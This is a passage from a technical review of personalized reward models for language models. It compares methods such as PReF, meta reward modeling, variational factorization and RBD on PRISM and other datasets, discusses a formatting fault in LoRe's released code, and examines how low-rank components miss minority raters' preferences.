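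For example, suppose β = 1 and a rater has answered 12 questions about pairs that differ by 1 in detail and 0 in warmth, and each choice was nearly even. H then has 4 on its diagonal for detail and 1 for warmth. The uncertainty is 0.5 for another pair like these, 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in warmth alone, and 1.12 for a pair that differs by 1 in both, so the rule would choose the last pair. Pairs with larger differences score higher under this rule, and they are also the most informative.

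However, the rule ignores how predictable the answer is. A new answer multiplies the determinant of H, a standard measure of total information, by

1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ.

At equal uncertainty, the second term is therefore about five times as large for a pair with a predicted choice probability of 50% as for a pair with one of 95%. Including p(1 − p) in the selection rule would account for this, but the estimate of p is itself unreliable early in the process.

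Shenfeld and colleagues also derive a confidence bound for the predicted reward difference. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of components, K, and is about 3,000 when K is eight. This factor is the same for all pairs, so it doesn't affect which pair PReF selects, but it makes the bound far too loose for a developer to use in deciding when to stop asking for comparisons.

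A suitable pair of responses can be hard to find. Among score differences of a given length, the most uncertain one lies along ν, the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. PReF tries to generate one response with component scores ν/2 and another with scores −ν/2 by steering a language model as it writes. But the prompt may have no sensible response with those scores. If warm responses are nearly always informal too, a pair that differs only in warmth may be impossible or read strangely. Steering also relies on the component scores being accurate for unusual text, where errors are most likely. Since only the difference matters, a developer could instead search a pool of existing responses for a pair that differs roughly along ν. This limits which differences are available, but a language model doesn't have to write new text after each of the rater's answers.

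Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 selected questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. They also compared PReF with VPL and PAL on their Attributes dataset after different numbers of answers. They describe these results as AUC in the text but as win rates in the table caption.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
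| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

GPT-4o simulated these raters, so this is the favourable case in the information calculation, with long differences and large variation between raters. Shenfeld and colleagues also used 15 selected questions in a study with 28 volunteers, but they had no comparison group answering random questions, so whether selecting questions reduces the number needed remains untested on people.

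### Reweighting a set of guesses

A developer can also train several complete reward functions in advance and use the new rater's answers to weight them. Hypothesis reweighting, which Yoonho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an ensemble of reward heads on a shared network. The network and heads then stay fixed, and each head receives a weight that falls exponentially with its loss on the new rater's comparisons. Luo and colleagues' method and MiCRo use the same kind of rule.

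Deciding between a few candidates takes much less information than estimating eight numbers. Suppose the only candidates are Ruth's and Sam's reward functions, and they start with equal weights. If Ruth makes ten independent choices between pairs like A and B, the odds in favour of her reward function typically rise to about 13 to 1, which gives it a weight of 0.93.

The disadvantage is that if the rule adds up the losses, as Bayes' theorem requires, it eventually puts nearly all the weight on the best single head as data accumulates, even when a mixture of heads would fit the rater better. Logistic regression would find the mixture.

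Luo and colleagues' earlier test with random directions suggests that this kind of rule can clearly beat one shared reward, but the test's "users" were categories of test data, which are probably easier to tell apart than people.

### Learning a good starting point

Meta reward modeling chooses the components and starting weights so that the weights adapt well to a new rater from few comparisons. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly simulate the arrival of a new rater during training. They split the comparisons of a rater in the training data into a smaller and a larger set, take one gradient step on the rater's weights using the smaller set, and measure the loss on the larger set. They then adjust the components and the shared starting weights w₀ to reduce that loss, giving more influence to raters whose losses are high.

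For a new rater, the components and w₀ stay fixed and the gradient step gives her weights:

w = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p)Δ,

where Δ is now the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's, p is the probability that the starting weights gave to her choice, and α is the step size. Surprising answers move the weights furthest. For example, suppose the starting weights are the average of Ruth's, Sam's and Tom's, (0, 0.5), and α = 0.5. If Sam chooses C over A, then Δ = (−2, 2.5) and p = 0.78, so his weights become (−0.22, 0.78). The model now has a better estimate of how much he likes warmth, but also wrongly has him disliking detail, because one comparison can't separate the two.

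A single small step is a form of shrinkage because it keeps the weights close to w₀. In Cai and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, the weights may hardly have moved. The step size was 0.001, and Adam, the optimizer, changes each weight by about that amount on its first step. This would barely change a prediction unless component scores differ by hundreds. But accuracy for unseen raters rose as they provided more examples, which suggests that the step had some effect.

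For unseen PRISM participants, meta reward modeling predicted 65.2% of choices, compared with 64.2% for one shared reward, but it used embeddings from a newer pretrained model. With the older embeddings, it predicted 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also varied the number of components. One component gives everyone the same ranking unless someone's weight changes sign, so adding a second directly tests the value of personal weights. The second component improved results only slightly, and further components made no noticeable difference.

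### Predicting the weights with an encoder

Variational reward factorization, introduced in an April 2026 paper, replaces the fitting step with an encoder, a network that takes the new rater's comparisons and outputs her weights. The encoder is trained together with K components, each of which also has a location in a shared "preference space". For a new rater, the encoder, the components and their locations stay fixed, and only the encoder's output changes.

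The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over that space, with a mean and a variance in every dimension. The method then multiplies the distributions, so their precisions (inverse variances) add, as Fisher information does. For example, if one comparison has mean 1 and variance 1 in some dimension, and another has mean 3 and variance 0.25, the result has mean 2.6 and variance 0.2. The second comparison counts four times as much because its variance is a quarter as large.

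Each component has a distribution in the same space as the rater's, and components whose distributions are closer to the rater's get larger weights. The squared distance between two distributions is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations, divided by the number of dimensions. A softmax turns the negated distances into positive weights that sum to 1.

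If all the components' distributions have the same spread, a rater's own uncertainty adds the same amount to every distance and cancels in the softmax. Her weights then depend only on the mean, however few comparisons she has made, so her uncertainty does not shrink them. To produce shrinkage, the encoder has to learn to place raters with little data near the middle.

The training loss includes a separate adjustment that treats disagreement among the components as uncertainty and moves the predicted probability closer to 50%. Suppose two components have equal weight and their reward differences are 2 and −1. Their average of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.62 without the adjustment, which lowers it to 0.59. A rater with all her weight on one component gets no adjustment, even if that weight is based on a single answer.

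The predicted probabilities became more reliable. On PRISM, the average gap between them and the observed frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with a shared reward to 2.7. Accuracy for unseen PRISM participants was 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the shared reward. Without the adjusted loss, accuracy was 58.1%, so the encoder's personal weights alone did not beat the shared reward.

The method outperformed PAL, its closest competitor on PRISM, by the widest margin when each unseen rater had provided just one comparison. One comparison gives very little information about eight weights, so this advantage probably comes mainly from a better model of what raters have in common.

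The encoder takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a rater's weights, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them by gradient descent. The difference hardly matters for one person, who takes far longer to answer a question, but for a million people it cuts computing time from more than 30 hours to less than ten minutes.

### Writing the answers into the network

Language models that read a rater's earlier comparisons in the prompt often fail to use the recorded choices. Wang and colleagues, whose label-swapping test showed this, proposed preference-aligned test-time training in September 2026 as a remedy. It stores the choices in a matrix W inside the language model. The model, its reward head and the matrix's starting value W₀ are learned beforehand. For each of a new rater's comparisons, the method adds

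ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

to W, where k⁺ and k⁻ are the inputs to this matrix for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction derived from the reward head, and η is the step size. This is a step of gradient descent on a loss simple enough for a formula to give the gradient, so the method needs no backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation that normally produces gradients.

For a new response with input k, the matrix's output then changes by

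ηv × Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k.

A response moves along v if it resembles the rater's earlier choices more than the responses she rejected, and in the opposite direction if it resembles the rejected responses more. Swapping all the labels exactly reverses this change, so the method necessarily uses the labels. Unlike the step in meta reward modeling, this change has no factor of 1 − p, so a choice to which the model gave a high probability counts as much as one to which it gave a low probability.

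Wang and colleagues report results up to 5.85 percentage points better than the best competing methods. Those methods are also personalized, so the comparison doesn't measure how much personalization improves on a shared reward. At least one of the datasets, UF-P-2, also uses simulated raters with strongly opposed tastes, whose choices a shared reward can predict no better than chance.

### Using responses that nobody has judged

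Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, try to compensate for a new rater's few comparisons with a large pool of responses that no rater has seen. Their model has the same form as LoRe and learns its components from the raters in the training data. It then estimates a new rater's weights from her comparisons and from labels it assigns to responses in the pool.

To label a single response as good or bad for someone, the model needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which comparisons alone don't provide. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the preferred response to the second prompt scores far below the rejected response to the first. They therefore add a penalty on the squared average of each pair's scores, which pushes both pairs towards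 0.5 and −0.5.

Next, the method uses the rater's own comparisons to estimate the probability that she would choose a response with a given score. It labels pool responses with a high probability as good and those with a low probability as bad, and ignores the rest. It then trains a new model on the real comparisons and these labels, and repeats the process.

The pool contains no new answers from the rater. Under the Bradley–Terry model with fixed components, the information about her weights is still the sum of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ over the comparisons she made. The pool can help only in other ways, such as by improving the components during training or by favouring weights that separate responses into clearly good and clearly bad ones. If the first guess about a rater is wrong, training on the labels assigned to her may reinforce the error.

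### Gains over a shared reward

The table gives accuracy for unseen raters. The results for meta reward modeling use the older embeddings.

| Method | Dataset | Raters | Shared reward | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational factorization | PersonalLLM, very diverse | Simulated | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Variational factorization | Reddit summaries | Real | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Variational factorization | PRISM | Real | 60.2% | 61.6% |
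| Meta reward modeling | Reddit summaries | Real | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Meta reward modeling | PRISM | Real | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| PerSPL | PersonalLLM, near uniform | Simulated | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| PerSPL | HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| PerSPL | Reddit summaries | Real | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | Real | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The gains are 4.6 to 8 points for simulated raters and 0.7 to 5.1 points for real ones. The largest gain for real raters depends on a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' shared reward predicted 65.2% of choices between Reddit summaries, barely more than the 64.6% that the pretrained reward model predicted before any fitting. Cai and colleagues reached 68.2% with a shared reward and the same number of comparisons per seen rater. PerSPL would lead that baseline by about two points, though the two studies used different embeddings and splits of the data.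 On HelpSteer2, fitting a shared reward lowered accuracy from the pretrained model's 67.4%, and that drop accounts for about half of PerSPL's eight-point lead.

In Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, each unseen rater supplied 12 comparisons. PerSPL's lead there was 2.9 points, but each method's accuracy varied by two to three points between runs.

Gains of one or two points on real raters are about what we would expect from a few comparisons, given the information calculation. They are also small enough to come from differences in how the methods train the part all raters share. Testing a personalized model against its own population reward can distinguish these explanations, whereas testing it against a separately trained shared reward can't. Xu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues did not test against the model's own population reward, but Eldagla and colleagues did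 so for RBD, including with few comparisons from real raters.

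## Do individual weights improve predictions for real people?

The most direct tests so far found no improvement. Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to real people's choices from two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, and its personal weights predicted held-out choices no better than its population reward. But Bose and colleagues had reported that LoRe predicted the choices of unseen PRISM raters ten percentage points more accurately than one shared reward. A fault in LoRe's released code may account for the difference, although the published numbers don't fully fit that explanation.

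### Three datasets of human choices

PRISM's 1,500 participants joined in 2023 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Kirk and colleagues report that each participant wrote a prompt, saw responses from up to four language models, and scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and the participant scored two of its responses at every later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores. Researchers turn the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

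Two features of PRISM make personal tastes hard to find. Participants wrote their own prompts, so different people rarely judged the same responses. The models also had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, which leaves someone like Tom, who dislikes detail, few chances to show that preference.

Community Alignment has 15,000 participants in five countries, some of whom made hundreds of comparisons. The Reddit dataset, often called TLDR, has far fewer people but much more data on each. Every comparison consists of a Reddit post, two summaries of it and the identity of the worker who chose between them. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons, who averaged about 4,000 each, but trained on only a small part of this data.

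| Study and dataset | Seen raters | Unseen raters | Comparisons per seen rater | Comparisons per unseen rater for fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 | 643 | 3.84 on average | 3.87 on average |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 | 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| RBD, Community Alignment | 140 | 60 | Median about 225, including held-out ones | 5, 10, 25 or 50 |

For PRISM, Bose and colleagues left out people with fewer than six conversations, then used half of each remaining person's conversations for fitting and half for testing. They repeated every experiment 20 times with different random splits.

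### LoRe's published results

The table gives the accuracy that Bose and colleagues reported. The Reddit results are for 150 comparisons per seen rater.

| Method | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 58.8% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| One shared reward | 64.0% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 64.4% | 63.8% |
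| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

LoRe did surprisingly well on unseen raters in PRISM. It beat the shared reward by ten points, even though fewer than four comparisons provide very little information about a person's weights, as calculated in the previous section. VPL and PAL both did worse than the shared reward on the same people.

On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the shared reward for unseen raters was 2.4 points. With only 100 comparisons per seen rater, the lead was 6.2 points, because the shared reward dropped to 60.0% while LoRe still reached 66.2%. Adding 1,000 comparisons in total improved the shared reward by 4.3 points, which suggests that it was short of data or poorly regularized. Cai and colleagues' shared reward, described in the previous section, reached 68.2% on Reddit summaries, higher than LoRe with personal weights, though the two studies may have used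 different raters and splits.

### The fault in the released code

LoRe's released code converts each response to text before computing an embedding. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected response as a Python list. Converting a list to text adds square brackets and quotation marks around its contents, so a model could tell the two responses apart by punctuation alone, regardless of the rater's preferences.

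The held-out comparisons had the same fault, so relying on the punctuation worked there too. It also pushed all of LoRe's components towards the one direction in the embedding that detects the punctuation. Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses alike and removed the 151 of 12,999 turns that had no rejected response. Held-out accuracy then fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the base reward model.

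An accuracy of 98% on human choices should have raised suspicion anyway, since people in the retest study from the first section repeated their earlier choices only 68% of the time.

Eldagla and colleagues don't name the dataset when they describe the drop, but it is almost certainly PRISM. They had to compute their PRISM embeddings twice because the fault made the first set unusable. The accuracies also fit PRISM, since the base reward model scores 59.0% on it and about 64% on Community Alignment.

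It is harder to explain how a fault that produces 98% could have led to the published 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues as evidence that the fault affected the published numbers. However, the shared reward in the published table is also a linear function of the embedding, so it should have detected the brackets as easily as LoRe did, but it scored only 61.0%. Perhaps the published experiments used an earlier version of the code, or the fault affected only part of the data. A formatting cue would explain LoRe's identical accuracy for seen and unseen raters, but so would a preference that everyone shares.

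The 71.0% is therefore not reliable evidence that personal weights improve predictions. But the 59% isn't a corrected version of it, because Eldagla and colleagues used different raters and splits. Readers also can't check the private correspondence.

Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the Reddit or PersonalLLM experiments, so those results remain uncertain. The shared reward scored 64.3% on the Reddit data. It should have scored close to 98% there too if the fault had been present throughout that data, so the lower score is some evidence that it wasn't.

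The released code had a second fault. It took the base reward model's scores from a column of numbers in one of the network's internal layers instead of from the final scoring layer. This may not have affected the published table, because its base accuracy for PRISM, 58.0% over all raters, is close to the 59.0% that Eldagla and colleagues obtained from the correct layer.

### Removing the personal part

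Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 200 raters from Community Alignment, then set the personal deviations to zero to measure their contribution. They tried five values of K between 1 and 20, with five random seeds for each.

The base reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. RBD did 3.0 points better, while LoRe, trained on the same correctly formatted data, did 3.2 points worse because it overfitted. Setting RBD's deviations to zero changed its accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs, so a one-point change would have been about five times the standard deviation. All of RBD's improvement over the base model therefore came from learning what these raters have in common.

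The deviations made no detectable difference at any of the nine penalty strengths that Eldagla and colleagues tried, from 16 down to zero. There was also no gain among the raters with the most comparisons, either the 141 with at least 200 or the 37 with at least 250.

On PRISM, RBD's population reward predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the base model. A rater's own fitted reward again predicted their choices no better than one fitted to another rater chosen at random.

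The test with new raters is the closest to how a developer would use these models. Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 140 raters, froze the components and population weights, and then estimated only the deviations for 60 new raters. The last column gives the average difference and its standard deviation over three seeds, in percentage points.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Base reward model | Population reward | With personal deviations | Personal minus population |
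|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped on average. The loss at five comparisons is smaller than its standard deviation, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the penalty was probably too weak for such small samples.

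After five comparisons, the adapted model still beat the base reward model by 1.6 points, but ignoring the new rater's answers would have given better predictions. A study that compared the adapted model only with the base model could therefore have reported a successful personalization method.

### Could RBD have found personal tastes?

A method that can't detect personal tastes would also produce these results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data with known differences between raters. The first test used the 60 simulated raters described in the section on fitting. On one split of these data, a single reward function for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while each rater's own fitted reward predicted 91%. Using another rater's fitted reward instead lowered accuracy by 33 points. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same swap made almost no difference.

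In the second test, they planted an artificial preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They took the difference between the embeddings of each chosen and rejected response and replaced the part along one direction with the artificial preference. One group of raters favoured that direction and another favoured its opposite. With 15 comparisons per rater, held-out accuracy was 83% with the planted preference and 54% without it. Personal rewards predicted 88% of choices, and a single reward for everyone predicted 57%. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person for RBD to find some kinds of disagreement.

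But the planted preference was very strong. At the lowest nonzero strength that Eldagla and colleagues report, its size was half the median length of an embedding difference. If real differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, and the planted preference would be 32 times as large as the natural variation along its direction. Real differences aren't spread so evenly, but the test still gives little evidence of whether RBD could find weaker tastes. Two opposite camps are also easier to find than 1,000 people who each differ in several small ways.

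Both tests also rely on the embedding containing the information needed to distinguish raters. In the simulation, Eldagla and colleagues calculated raters' choices from the embeddings, and in the PRISM test they changed the embeddings directly. Neither test can show whether the embedding preserves the qualities that real people disagree about.

This is a serious gap, because all of RBD's embeddings come from one pretrained reward model (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2), which gives a single score for everyone. RBD keeps that network frozen, so it could miss tastes that a trainable network would find, as frozen networks did in Barreto and colleagues' simulation.

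RBD's rewards are also linear in the embedding, and the paper is a preprint with two real datasets. So Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with this embedding, kind of model and data, and don't claim that people have the same preferences.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Kang describes the evidence for personalization as mixed. He cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalization often matched or beat personalized ones, both at predicting choices and at producing good responses. This agrees with RBD's results, but several groups have reported gains of one or two points on real raters (see the previous section).

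Kirk and colleagues ran the largest experiment in which people judged models personalized to them. Two years after PRISM, 530 participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters;
- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together;
- a version fine-tuned with personal weights for each participant;
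- a Llama model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

Each person's weights combined a shared set of vectors into a short code, which the model received in front of each prompt. This is the same kind of weighted sum as before, but it produces an input to a language model instead of a reward.

When participants saw the first response from each model, they preferred the one with personal weights in 31.8% of trials. They chose the model trained on pooled preferences in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the prompted one in 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the original on a 100-point scale, and the model with personal weights 5.8 points above it, so about three-quarters of the improvement required no information about the individual. The remaining 1.5-point difference was statistically significant, but participants' rankings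 of whole conversations showed no significant difference between the two fine-tuned models.

This is some evidence that PRISM contains usable information about individuals, contrary to what RBD's results suggest. But the two fine-tuned models also had different training objectives, and only one had the extra vectors. None of the four models used another participant's weights, so we can't tell whether the small advantage came from personalization or from the different training. The two-year gap could also have weakened any personal effect, although 92% of participants agreed that their written preferences from 2023 still described them.

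Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met that user's requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. The table compares InternLM2, an existing reward model with no personalization, with three reward models that they fine-tuned.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
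|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |

VPL beat the shared reward by six to ten points in two of the three subject areas, but PAL did no better than chance. InternLM2 beat them all without any information about the users. One reason is that the two answers also differed in general quality. Human evaluators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, so a model could often choose correctly by picking the more helpful answer.

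These results provide little evidence about weights fitted to a person's choices. Ma and colleagues had only one question per user, so they had to adapt the personalized methods, and they did not test LoRe. By default, they left the user's history out of the reward model's input because adding it made ordinary reward models less accurate. The preferred answers are those that meet a list of requirements, and the users did not choose between the answers.

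*Rethinking Personalized Generation* tests LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL on XRec, a collection of Amazon, Yelp and Google data for explaining recommendations. It reports that a small shared network matched these methods without fitting any weights to a person's comparisons. The network takes an embedding of the user's profile as input, so it is personalized too. This result suggests that personal weights may be unnecessary when a text profile is available, but it doesn't show that one reward is enough for everyone.

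The XRec results measure how closely the selected text overlaps with text the user wrote, which may not reflect what the user would choose. Two common measures of overlap, ROUGE-L and BLEU, gave the highest score to the same candidate out of 64 in only 17% to 28% of cases.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of individual weights first requires a strong shared reward for comparison. Eldagla and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression with one reward direction for all raters, which predicted 57.6% of choices on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. RBD's population reward also uses a single direction, but it reached 63.3% and 70.5% in the same comparison. Those gaps of more than five points must come from how the two directions were trained, for instance from the penalties. A researcher who compared the full RBD model with the logistic regression could easily have credited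 this improvement to personal weights.

The shared-reward baseline should have the same embeddings and training data as the personalized model, and get as much tuning. Setting each rater's deviations from the shared reward to zero is a useful additional test, but it can't replace this baseline. If the penalty on deviations is weak, they can include tastes that everyone shares, so removing them would lower accuracy even if the raters all agreed.

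Another check is to predict each rater's choices with someone else's weights. If accuracy doesn't fall, the weights contain no useful information about the individual. Even if it does fall, the rater's own weights may not predict better than a shared reward. For responses A and B in the earlier example, giving Ruth, Sam and Tom their own weights predicts 71% of their choices. Giving each of them the weights of one of the other two at random predicts 42%, and always predicting B gets 56%. The swap lowers accuracy by 29 points, which overstates the 15-point benefit of personalization because the wrong person's weights predict worse than no personal weights.

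Researchers also need to split the data by prompt. If a rater picks the best of four responses, that one decision gives three comparisons with the same winner. If researchers split these at random between training and test data, a model could predict the test comparisons more easily because it was trained on others with the same winner. A base reward model that never saw the training data would not have this advantage, so comparing the two models would be unfair. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole conversation turns on Community Alignment and whole prompts in their simulation.

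When people write their own prompts, a shared reward can also capture some personal differences. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled data may learn which responses suit the people who tend to ask certain questions. This is a legitimate advantage of the shared reward, but it leaves less for personal weights to add. Having many raters judge the same responses would show their differences more clearly, but it might overstate the gain from personal weights in ordinary use, where people choose their own questions.

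The test set has to be large enough to detect the gains researchers are looking for. If personal weights change the predicted choice in 10% of 4,000 independent test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about half a percentage point, so a gain of one point would be barely detectable. Comparisons from the same person aren't fully independent, so researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling raters as well as comparisons. Repeating the fit with new random seeds measures only how stable the training is.

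The raters themselves should make the choices. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant and rank the four models after reading that person's conversations. GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the participant in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The favourites implied by people's own ratings and rankings matched in 68.8%. Trained reward models are no better as substitutes. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalized responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings.

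The outcome should also be choices, since a method can predict personal scores better without predicting any more choices, as PEBS did.

A test that finds no benefit from individual weights also needs planted preferences of several strengths, including weak ones. These should depend on properties of the text itself, such as its length or number of adverbs, as in the simulation by Barreto and colleagues. The method could then find them only if the embedding preserved the relevant information. Running this test with both a frozen and a trainable network, on raters with hundreds of comparisons each, would help show whether RBD found no personal tastes because they are too weak to matter or because its embedding had lost the information needed to detect them.

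## What happens to raters whose preferences the components miss?

A shared model can predict most raters' choices well and still do no better than guessing for a few. Each rater's fitted reward is a weighted mix of the components learned in training, so if a rater cares about something those components don't capture, her fitted reward leaves it out.

### The part that no weights can recover

Let θ be a rater's true reward direction, the list of numbers that multiplies the embedding to give her reward. If the components are linear in the embedding, every set of signed weights gives a direction in the space that the components span. We can split θ into the closest direction in that space and a remainder perpendicular to it:

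θ = θ_in + θ_out.

For two responses whose embeddings differ by Δ, the rater's true reward difference is θ_in · Δ + θ_out · Δ. The weights can reproduce the first term but have no effect on the second. If the features of the responses vary independently, each with variance one, the average squared error of the predicted difference is at least ‖θ_out‖².

Suppose responses differ in detail, warmth and humour, but the components cover only detail and warmth. Nina dislikes detail and likes humour, so her direction is (−0.8, 0, 0.6). The closest the model can get is (−0.8, 0, 0). If the first response in a pair has 1 more unit of detail and 3 more of humour, the difference is (1, 0, 3). Her true reward difference is −0.8 + 1.8 = +1.0, and she chooses the first response 73% of the time. The model calculates −0.8 and gives that choice a probability of 31%, so it wrongly predicts that she will usually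 choose the second response.

If feature differences are normally distributed, the share of pairs the model misranks is the angle between the two directions divided by 180°. Nina's angle is 37°, so the model misranks about 20% of pairs. These are mostly pairs that differ a lot in humour, which the components miss.

More answers from Nina won't fix this while the components stay frozen. If each of her two weights has a standard error of s, the average squared error is roughly 2s² + 0.36. More answers shrink the first term but not the second, which is the squared length of her remainder. They also reduce the model's uncertainty about her weights, so that uncertainty doesn't reflect the error that remains.

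If humorous responses are usually warm too, a weight on warmth captures part of her taste for humor. Sam's weight on detail similarly served as a proxy for warmth when the list of named attributes omitted warmth.

Simplex weights miss more raters' preferences because they only allow mixtures that lie between the components. If the two components are detail and warmth, the mixture closest to Nina's direction is 0.1 of detail and 0.9 of warmth. It ranks only 47% of pairs as she would, slightly worse than guessing. LoRe is unlikely to learn a component that scores detail negatively if few training raters share her dislike of detail.

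### Why small groups lose out

Training chooses the components that best fit the raters as a whole. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 care only about detail, 35 only about warmth and five only about humour, all equally strongly. Their reward directions form a matrix with 100 rows, whose squared singular values are 60, 35 and 5. The best rank-two approximation by squared error keeps detail and warmth and drops humour, yet it explains 95% of the variation. A developer aiming for 95% would stop at those two components.

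For the five raters who like humour, the approximation gives every response the same reward, so the model predicts their choices correctly only half the time. This barely lowers average accuracy. If the model predicts 80% of the other 95 raters' choices, its accuracy over all 100 is 78.5%.

A squared singular value depends on both how strong a preference is and how many people share it. If the five raters cared three times as strongly, their squared singular value would be 5 × 9 = 45, and the best approximation would drop the preference of the 35 who like warmth. Models fitted to choices minimize the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared error, but the two behave similarly when reward differences are small.

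Recommender systems have the same problem. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study a table of ratings in which a majority and a minority like entirely different items. The minority's preferences correspond to the smallest singular values, so over a range of cutoffs a low-rank approximation removes exactly those preferences. Minority users then get recommendations for popular items.

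A rater whose preferences the components miss may end up with roughly the reward that suits everyone else. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a single pooled preference is further from the minority's preference than from the majority's, and that the minority's error grows with the size of the majority. With a majority share of m, the pooled probability differs from the minority's by m times the gap between the groups, and from the majority's by 1 − m times that gap. With a 95% majority, the minority's error is therefore 19 times the majority's.

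### Three causes that need different remedies

The components miss the five raters above because there are so few of them. A model can also fail someone because it has too few comparisons from people with her taste, or because the embedding doesn't record the feature she cares about. These three causes produce similar-looking results but need different remedies.

| Cause | More components | More comparisons from such raters, then refitting | A separate reward function on the same embedding |
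|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters share the taste | Helps | Helps if they then count for more in the total | Works if the rater has answered enough questions |
| Few comparisons | May add noise | Helps | Fails until there are more |
| Feature missing from the embedding | No effect | No effect | Fails however many there are |

A developer can test whether the components or the embedding cause the shared model to miss a rater's preferences. If the rater has answered thousands of questions, the developer can fit a reward function to her answers alone, using the same frozen embedding. If this function predicts her choices and the shared model doesn't, the problem is the components. If both fail but she gives the same answers when asked twice, the embedding has probably lost information that her choices depend on, and the developer needs to train the network that produces it or replace that network.

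### More components or more influence

A third component would serve all 100 raters perfectly. But a developer who chooses K by average held-out accuracy would see a rise of only 1.5 points, from 78.5% to 80%, and might decide against adding it. Accuracy for the five raters would rise by 30 points, so it makes sense to check each rater's accuracy before choosing K. The model would also have to learn the humour component almost entirely from those five raters' answers.

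Giving each rater equal weight, as LoRe does, may not be enough. If the five made 20 comparisons each and everyone else made 200, equal weighting would raise the five's influence from 0.5% to 5%, but they still wouldn't get a component when K is two.

Giving each group equal weight goes further, but the developer has to know the groups. In the example, all three squared singular values become equal, so every two-dimensional space explains two-thirds of the total. The fit could therefore drop any of the groups, including the 60 raters who like detail.

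Users can do the reweighting themselves. Fedorova and colleagues prove that if enough majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, they can raise the minority's largest singular value above the cutoff. If they do this too much, the system starts to treat them as minority users. In a simulation with Goodreads data, a language model fine-tuned to recommend books gave readers with niche tastes mostly popular titles. Adding niche books to the records of many mainstream readers improved the recommendations for niche readers, with little effect on overall accuracy. The recommender wasn't a low-rank model, so the simulation doesn't test the singular-value explanation.

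### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that principal component analysis can represent one group worse than another. On photographs of faces, the error was higher for women than for men, even when the sample had equal numbers of each.

Their alternative minimizes the largest loss of any group. A group's loss is its average squared error under the shared components minus the error it would have under the same number of components chosen to fit that group best. Some groups are hard to summarize even with their own components. Without the subtraction, the method might sacrifice accuracy for an easy group without helping a hard one.

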